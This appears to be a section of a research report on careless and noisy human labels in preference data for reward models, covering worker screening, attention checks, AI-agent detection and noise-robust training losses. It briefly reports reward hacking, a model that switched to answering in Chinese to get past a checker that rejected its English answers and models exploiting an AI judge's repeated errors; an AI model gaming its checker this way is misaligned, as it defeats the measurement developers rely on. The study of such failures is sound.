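When Pan and colleagues reversed 10% of one kind of label and 20% of the other, their method did about as well as when they reversed both at similar rates. On HelpSteer, it explained 32% to 33% of the variation in the correct labels, compared with 34% when both rates were 10% and 31% when both were 20%. They report this comparison only for their own method, which is designed to discard suspicious labels, so an ordinary reward model might do worse. The reversed labels were also unrelated to length, style or any other feature that a careless rater might use as a shortcut.

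None of these experiments simulated raters who pick the longer or more fluent reply without reading. The prediction that such raters do more harm than random ones therefore rests on the formulas and on the evidence that reward models learn to favor length.

Automatic checkers used in subjects such as mathematics also make mistakes, and research on them offers some indirect support. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, concludes that systematic errors behave much like noise when the model can't exploit them. In one set of experiments, researchers replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones that the model tended to give. Accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

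Models can also learn to get around a checker's mistakes. The review describes a model that answered in Chinese because the checker kept rejecting its English answers. It also reports that training with AI judges that were at most 81% accurate made a model worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

Training on preference labels, by contrast, still helped when 45% of them were wrong at random. The tasks and training methods differ too much for a direct comparison, but a likely reason for the contrast is that an AI judge tends to repeat its mistakes, which the model can exploit.

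Tolerance of corrupted labels also depends on the model and the subject. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Qwen models tolerated up to 70% corrupted labels in mathematics and science, but did worse on graph problems when 50% of the labels were corrupted. Llama models also did worse at 50%, and in mathematics they learned the wrong answers almost as fast as the right ones.

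## Screening workers and correcting for carelessness in training

Developers can keep some careless labels out of a dataset by choosing and checking workers, and they can train in ways that limit the damage from the rest. Screening works best when it tests something only a person who has read the replies could get right. Correction during training depends on how the errors are distributed, and several popular methods assume a distribution that careless workers' errors don't follow.

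### Warnings, pay and the choice of workers

The cheapest remedy is to warn workers that they will be penalized for careless answers. *The effectiveness of warning statements in reducing careless responding* (Brühlmann, Memeti and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 812 MTurk workers, who answered a 300-item personality questionnaire for $1.82. One group saw a warning that careless respondents could be detected, would lose their pay and might face further penalties. A second group had to type out the same warning, which was shown as an image to prevent copying and pasting. A control group saw no warning.

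Showing the warning did not significantly change any of nine measures of carelessness. The page had about 55 words, which take an ordinary reader about 14 seconds to read, but half the group spent eight seconds or less on it. Typing out the warning improved five of the nine measures by 0.16 to 0.25 standard deviations, although two of these improvements were not significant in a second type of test.

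Even these gains may have come from making people quit. Typing the warning usually took more than three minutes, and only 229 people in that group finished the survey, compared with 289 in the control group. Of those who finished, 144 in the typing group passed all six attention checks, compared with 159 in the control group. If the groups started at about the same size, typing the warning did not increase the number of careful workers, but it removed more careless workers than careful ones. That is still useful to a developer who pays only for finished work.

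Brühlmann and colleagues cite two earlier studies with more encouraging results. In one, a warning raised the pass rate on attention checks by eight percentage points. In the other, warned participants became careless later in the survey than unwarned ones. Their own trial could easily have missed an effect smaller than about 0.2 standard deviations. A warning is easy to add, but developers shouldn't rely on it.

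Raising the rate per comparison doesn't by itself make reading more attractive than skipping. Doubling the 20 cents in the earlier example would double both the $6 an hour that a reader earns and the $36 that a fast clicker earns. Pay that depends on hidden checks can reverse the incentive. Suppose a developer hides ten comparisons with known answers in each batch and pays only workers who get at least eight right. Someone who flips a coin passes 5% of the time and earns about $2 an hour on average, while a careful worker who gets 95% of them right still earns about $5.90. But if the checks are so easy that a skimmer passes them, skimming still pays about $36 an hour, so the checks need to include mistakes that only a reader would notice.

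Choosing a better platform can help far more than a warning, as the gap between Prolific and MTurk in 2024 showed. Approval ratings are a poor substitute, because customers approve almost everything, including AI-assisted work. Agley, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Quality control questions on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk)*, admitted only workers with a success rate above 95% and at least 100 completed tasks, yet about four in ten failed a set of simple checks. Amazon also charged extra for access to "Master" workers, but Agley and colleagues cite a study in which they did not seem to provide better data. CloudResearch's approved list did much better in Douglas and colleagues' comparison, probably because the company tested the workers itself.

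### What attention checks changed in a randomized trial

In November 2020, Agley and colleagues tested screening checks by randomly assigning MTurk workers to four groups, three of which had to pass checks before answering questionnaires about alcohol, depression and anxiety. To check location, they asked workers which emergency number to dial and what to call a pictured eggplant. To check attention, they asked whether workers had done business with Latveria, a country that exists only in Marvel comics, and included two questions with instructions to ignore the apparent question and choose particular answers.

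| Checks | Share who failed | Alcohol risk (0–46) | Depression (0–27) | Anxiety (0–21) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 13.6 | 10.2 | 8.6 |
| Two location checks | 16% | 12.1 | 8.5 | 7.3 |
| Three truthfulness and attention checks | 41% | 9.1 | 7.2 | 6.7 |
| All five | 43% | 9.3 | 7.1 | 6.2 |

Agley and colleagues randomly assigned workers to different screening checks, and the average depression score fell from the moderate to the mild range. Because assignment was random, the checks must have caused the difference. The researchers could not tell whether the checks had removed careless workers or workers who really were more depressed.

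The average scores suggest carelessness more than genuine illness. If 43% of the unchecked group would also have failed the checks, those people must have averaged about 14.4 on depression and 11.6 on anxiety to produce the group's overall scores. Clicking evenly across the options would give 13.5 and 10.5, the midpoints of the two scales. Genuine illness could produce the same averages, but it would be a coincidence for both to fall so close to the midpoints.

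Agley and colleagues put all the checks at the start so that nobody who failed would work unpaid for long. This is fair to workers but misses people who stop reading later, so in a rating job that lasts hours, the developer needs to spread checks through the session. The researchers also advise changing the content of the questions, because experienced workers learn to recognize them.

### The sellers' figures for AI detection

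*Authenticity checks* (Gordon, 2026) describes a test by Prolific in which ordinary attention checks caught only 32% of survey runs by AI agents and wrongly flagged 14% of people. A method based on mouse movements caught 94% of the runs and wrongly flagged 4% of people. Three visual illusions caught every agent, but 29% of people failed at least one of them. Prolific's own bot check, which it sells to customers, made no mistakes.

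A check that wrongly flagged none of about 125 people could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to 2.4%. The 125 agent runs are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they came from only five agents, one of which Prolific had built.

Prolific has a separate check for people who use chatbots, which looks for behaviour such as pasting text and switching tabs. Gordon reports that in testing, 98.7% of its flags were correct and it wrongly flagged 0.6% of honest answers. The 98.7% figure depends on how common AI use was in the test. If only 1% of submissions are AI-assisted, as Sehgal and colleagues estimate for Prolific, at most 63% of the flags would be correct, even if the check caught every case. The check works only on written answers, according to Prolific's *Introducing authenticity checks*, so it can't detect a rater who asks a chatbot which reply to click.

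Prolific's money-back offer doesn't establish that its bot check is accurate, because the company owes nothing for agents that the check misses. Under the terms in *What is the 100% Human Guarantee?*, customers receive double the cost of a submission in credits only if the check flags it. The guarantee does not cover people who use chatbots.

### Exclusion rules, repeated items and worker records

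A developer who chooses an exclusion rule after seeing the results can choose the rule that gives the result they want. Suppose two chatbots are equally good and the developer compares them under ten rules for removing raters, testing each time at the 5% significance level. If the ten tests were independent, there would be a 40% chance that at least one showed a significant difference. Real rules remove many of the same people, so the chance is lower, but it is still above 5%.

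Writing down the rule in advance prevents this, or at least exposes it. Brühlmann and colleagues had planned to measure consistency using pairs of questions with a correlation below −0.60. They found no such pairs, so they used pairs with a correlation below −0.144 instead. This measure showed the largest benefit from typing out the warning. Because the plan was public, readers can see the change and give that result less weight.

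Repeating comparisons can help a developer identify careless raters without knowing the correct answers. Suppose a careful rater chooses the reply they prefer 90% of the time. If they see the same pair again with the order swapped, they will make the same choice 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), compared with 50% for someone who flips a coin. If the developer repeats 20 pairs and requires at least 14 matches, about 94% of coin-flippers and 5% of careful raters will fail. Survey researchers can similarly check whether answers to related questions are consistent. WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* suggests comparing people's ages with how long they say they have lived at their current address.

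Twenty repeats are practical for someone who rates hundreds of pairs, but not for someone who rates ten. This is one reason to keep records of each worker across projects. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) used a version of the Dawid–Skene method to score 227 annotators in a public preference dataset. Most scores were between 0.5 and 0.8. The few below 0.4 mainly belonged to people who had labelled very few pairs, so these scores reflected a lack of evidence more than bad work. A second dataset didn't identify its annotators, so the researchers used each label's position in the file as a rough substitute.

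These records should contain the results of checks, because approvals provide little information. They also need updating because raters' standards drift, which is why *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits. A worker can lose income over a bad record, so a person should review it before the worker loses access. Prolific's *What are authenticity checks* promises workers such a review before the company puts an account on hold because of its flags.

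### Four corrections during training

Some bad labels will pass any screen. Researchers have therefore changed the loss, which is the measure of error that training tries to minimize.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that every label has the same known probability ε of being reversed, and that ε is below one half. Their corrected loss is

[(1 − ε) × loss on the recorded label − ε × loss on the opposite label] / (1 − 2ε).

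The subtraction cancels the effect of the reversed labels on average. Let *L* be the loss on the rater's real preference and *M* the loss on its opposite.

1. With probability 1 − ε the label is correct, and the top line of the formula is (1 − ε)*L* − ε*M*.
2. With probability ε the label is reversed, and the top line is (1 − ε)*M* − ε*L*.
3. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities and adding them makes the *M* terms cancel, which leaves [(1 − ε)² − ε²]*L*, or (1 − 2ε)*L*.
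4. Dividing by 1 − 2ε gives *L*, the loss that correct labels would have produced.

Correcting for carelessness makes the estimate less precise. If a fraction ε of the labels are reversed, training needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels to make up for it, which is 1.6 times as many when 10% are reversed and 25 times as many when 40% are.

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, assume instead that most labels are sound and a few are outliers. Their method, R³M, gives every comparison its own adjustment δ:

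P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*A − *r*B + δ)).

Here A is the reply that the rater chose. A large δ accounts for a strange choice without changing the two replies' scores, and a penalty on δ keeps it at zero for most comparisons. In ordinary training, a label's influence on the scores equals the probability that the model gave to the opposite choice, so it is 0.95 if the model scores the chosen reply three points below the other. R³M in effect caps this influence at a constant that the developer sets, such as 0.3.

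SelectiveRM, the method in Pan and colleagues' 2026 paper on optimal transport, discards labels that disagree with the reward model's predictions for similar texts. Optimal transport matches two collections of items so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. Here it matches the labelled replies to the reward model's predictions, and the mismatch is larger if the two texts differ in meaning or if the label differs from the predicted score. The developer sets the share of labels to match, and the method ignores the rest, which are the labels that match worst. The best share is roughly one minus the error rate, so the developer needs a good estimate of that rate.

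CleanRM, which a group also led by Pan published in October 2026, allows a different error rate for every item. It assumes that the developer has a small set of correct labels. Let μ be the chance that a good reply gets a bad label, and ν the chance that a bad reply gets a good one. Then

P(recorded as good) = (1 − μ − ν) × P(really good) + ν.

CleanRM trains a small network to estimate each item's error rates, μ and ν, from its text. It again uses optimal transport, adjusting the network until the corrected labels match the trusted ones for texts with similar meanings. The reward model then trains on a loss like Chowdhury and colleagues', but with each item's estimated error rates.

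The table shows one main result for each method. *R*² is the share of the variation in correct labels that the reward model explains.

| Method | Assumption about bad labels | Result | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant flip rate | Every label is equally likely to be wrong | Average reward of 0.99 on film reviews, with 40% of labels reversed | Ordinary direct preference optimization: 0.88 |
| R³M | Bad labels are rare outliers | Beat the starting model in 64.1% of dialogues | Ordinary direct preference optimization: 59.9% |
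| SelectiveRM | Bad labels clash with those on similar texts | *R*² of 0.308 on HelpSteer | ILDE, another method for noisy labels: 0.275 |
| CleanRM | Error rates vary by item, and some labels are known to be correct | *R*² of 0.343 on HelpSteer, with 5% of training labels clean | TrainRef, which also uses clean labels: 0.291 |

The last two rows come from tests with different simulated errors. In CleanRM's test, SelectiveRM reached 0.286. CleanRM's own result fell from 0.343 to 0.100 when Pan and colleagues replaced its item-by-item estimates with a single error rate, which shows how much worse a constant rate can perform when errors vary.

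R³M's advantage over simpler methods is less clear. On summaries, it beat the starting model 62.1% of the time. Training once, discarding the doubtful labels and training again reached 62.6%, but took twice as much computation. R³M treated only 1.2% of the labels in Anthropic's dialogue data as outliers, while Cleanlab flagged an inflated 39%.

### Whether careless workers fit the assumptions

A constant flip rate is a fair description of people who choose at random. A method that assumes a constant rate should also do well when tested on data with randomly chosen labels reversed, which *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes as a standard protocol.

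It does badly with raters who always pick the longer reply. In the earlier example, such raters supplied 20% of the labels and raised the longer reply's share from 40% to 52%. About 12% of the labels are the reverse of what the rater would have chosen after reading (20% × 60%). A developer who knew this figure and used the constant-rate loss would estimate the preference for the longer reply as

(0.52 − 0.12) / (1 − 2 × 0.12) = 53%.

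The correction pushes every preference away from 50%. It can restore a majority that random errors have weakened, but if a shared habit has reversed the majority, it moves the estimate further from the truth.

R³M has a different problem. Bukharin and colleagues prove that the error in its scores is at most a constant times

4*s*/*n* + *Ck*/*n*,

where *s* is the number of bad labels, *n* is the number of comparisons, *k* is the number of combinations of prompt and reply, and *C* is another constant. More data makes the first term vanish only if bad labels grow more slowly than the dataset. If a dataset of 10,000 comparisons has 100 bad labels and one of a million has 1,000, the term falls from 0.04 to 0.004. But if 5% of labels always come from careless workers, the counts are 500 and 50,000, and the term stays at 0.2. This does not prove that R³M fails, because the formula gives only an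 upper limit on the error. It means that the guarantee no longer promises improvement with more data.

In the example with long replies, the cap can make the result worse. Most labels favor the longer reply, so those labels don't look like outliers. With a cap of 0.3, R³M would learn scores that imply a 72% preference for the longer reply, compared with 52% in ordinary training.

R³M has nevertheless reduced the harm from some systematic errors. Bukharin and colleagues simulated short-sighted raters who gave more weight to the end of a robot's movements. On one task with the most short-sighted raters, a robot trained with R³M achieved 79% of the performance possible with the true reward, compared with 69% for ordinary training. Limiting the raters' influence may have helped because they still judged real performance, though only part of it.

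SelectiveRM looks for labels that disagree with those on similar texts. If careless raters favour long replies on every topic, their labels agree with each other, and the method may discard attentive raters' labels instead. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method could fail if errors resemble the regular patterns of correct labels.

CleanRM is the only one of the four that could, in principle, correct the preference for length. Trusted labels would reveal that the longer reply wins too often but never loses unfairly. Treating a win for the longer reply as the "good" label makes ν 20% and μ zero, so the corrected preference is

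(0.52 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 40%,

which is the true figure. A developer who already suspected length would need about 135 trusted comparisons of this kind for a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference between 52% and 40%. Finding an unknown shortcut, or one that raters use only on certain topics, would take many more.

The published tests don't show whether CleanRM achieves this in practice, because they used simulated errors that depended on another model's predictions, and ratings of single replies instead of comparisons. The method also needs trusted labels from people who read carefully, so it reduces the need for good screening but doesn't eliminate it.

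### Sincere minorities

Filtering out raters who disagree with the majority can remove people who sincerely hold an unusual view. Suppose quality decides half of all comparisons and taste decides the rest, and one rater in five has the opposite taste from the others. Attentive raters choose the better reply, or the one they like, 90% of the time. A minority rater then agrees with the majority's preference on 90% of the first half and 10% of the second, or 50% overall. A rater who flips a coin also reaches 50%, so a filter based on agreement can't tell the two apart. If taste decided every comparison, the filter would remove the minority before the coin-flippers, and Dawid–Skene would count the minority's votes as evidence against the replies they chose.

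Huang and colleagues' training method illustrates the trade-off. It classed 29% of one dataset's comparisons as ties and dropped them, compared with 12% under simple voting. It also gives more weight to comparisons on which reliable raters agree. With five equally reliable raters, a unanimous vote gets a weight of 0.88 and a three-to-two vote gets 0.51. Huang and colleagues say they don't intend to force a single correct answer, but the model still learns least from the comparisons on which people differ most. The method raised one model's win rate on a set of difficult requests from 43.7% to 46.6%, but this overall rate doesn't show whether the chatbot got worse for people with minority preferences.

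CleanRM leaves this choice to whoever supplies the trusted labels, as in the earlier example of practical help and sympathy.

The best reply to the objection is that a developer can check whether raters agree with themselves, without comparing them to the majority. In the example, raters with the minority taste repeat their choices 82% of the time, as often as everyone else, while coin-flippers repeat theirs only 50%.

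Repeated comparisons won't catch a worker who always picks the longer reply, because that worker gives the same answer each time. The developer also needs the padded and flawed replies described earlier, which expose that habit. A "no preference" option would keep attentive workers who have no opinion from failing the repeated comparisons. A worker who has a chatbot answer every comparison could do well on both tests and would need separate screening.

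Checks that don't compare workers' answers with the majority's can still change who remains in the sample. In Agley and colleagues' trial, 19% of the unchecked group said they were Hispanic, compared with 14% of those who passed all five checks and 11% of those who passed only the three truthfulness and attention checks. The checks may have excluded Hispanic workers who found the English difficult, or people who had falsely claimed to be Hispanic, as Pew Research Center found in opt-in polls. Offering the questions in Spanish would help distinguish these explanations. Developers can keep the excluded labels, record why each was excluded, and compare models trained with and without them to see whose preferences the filter removed.
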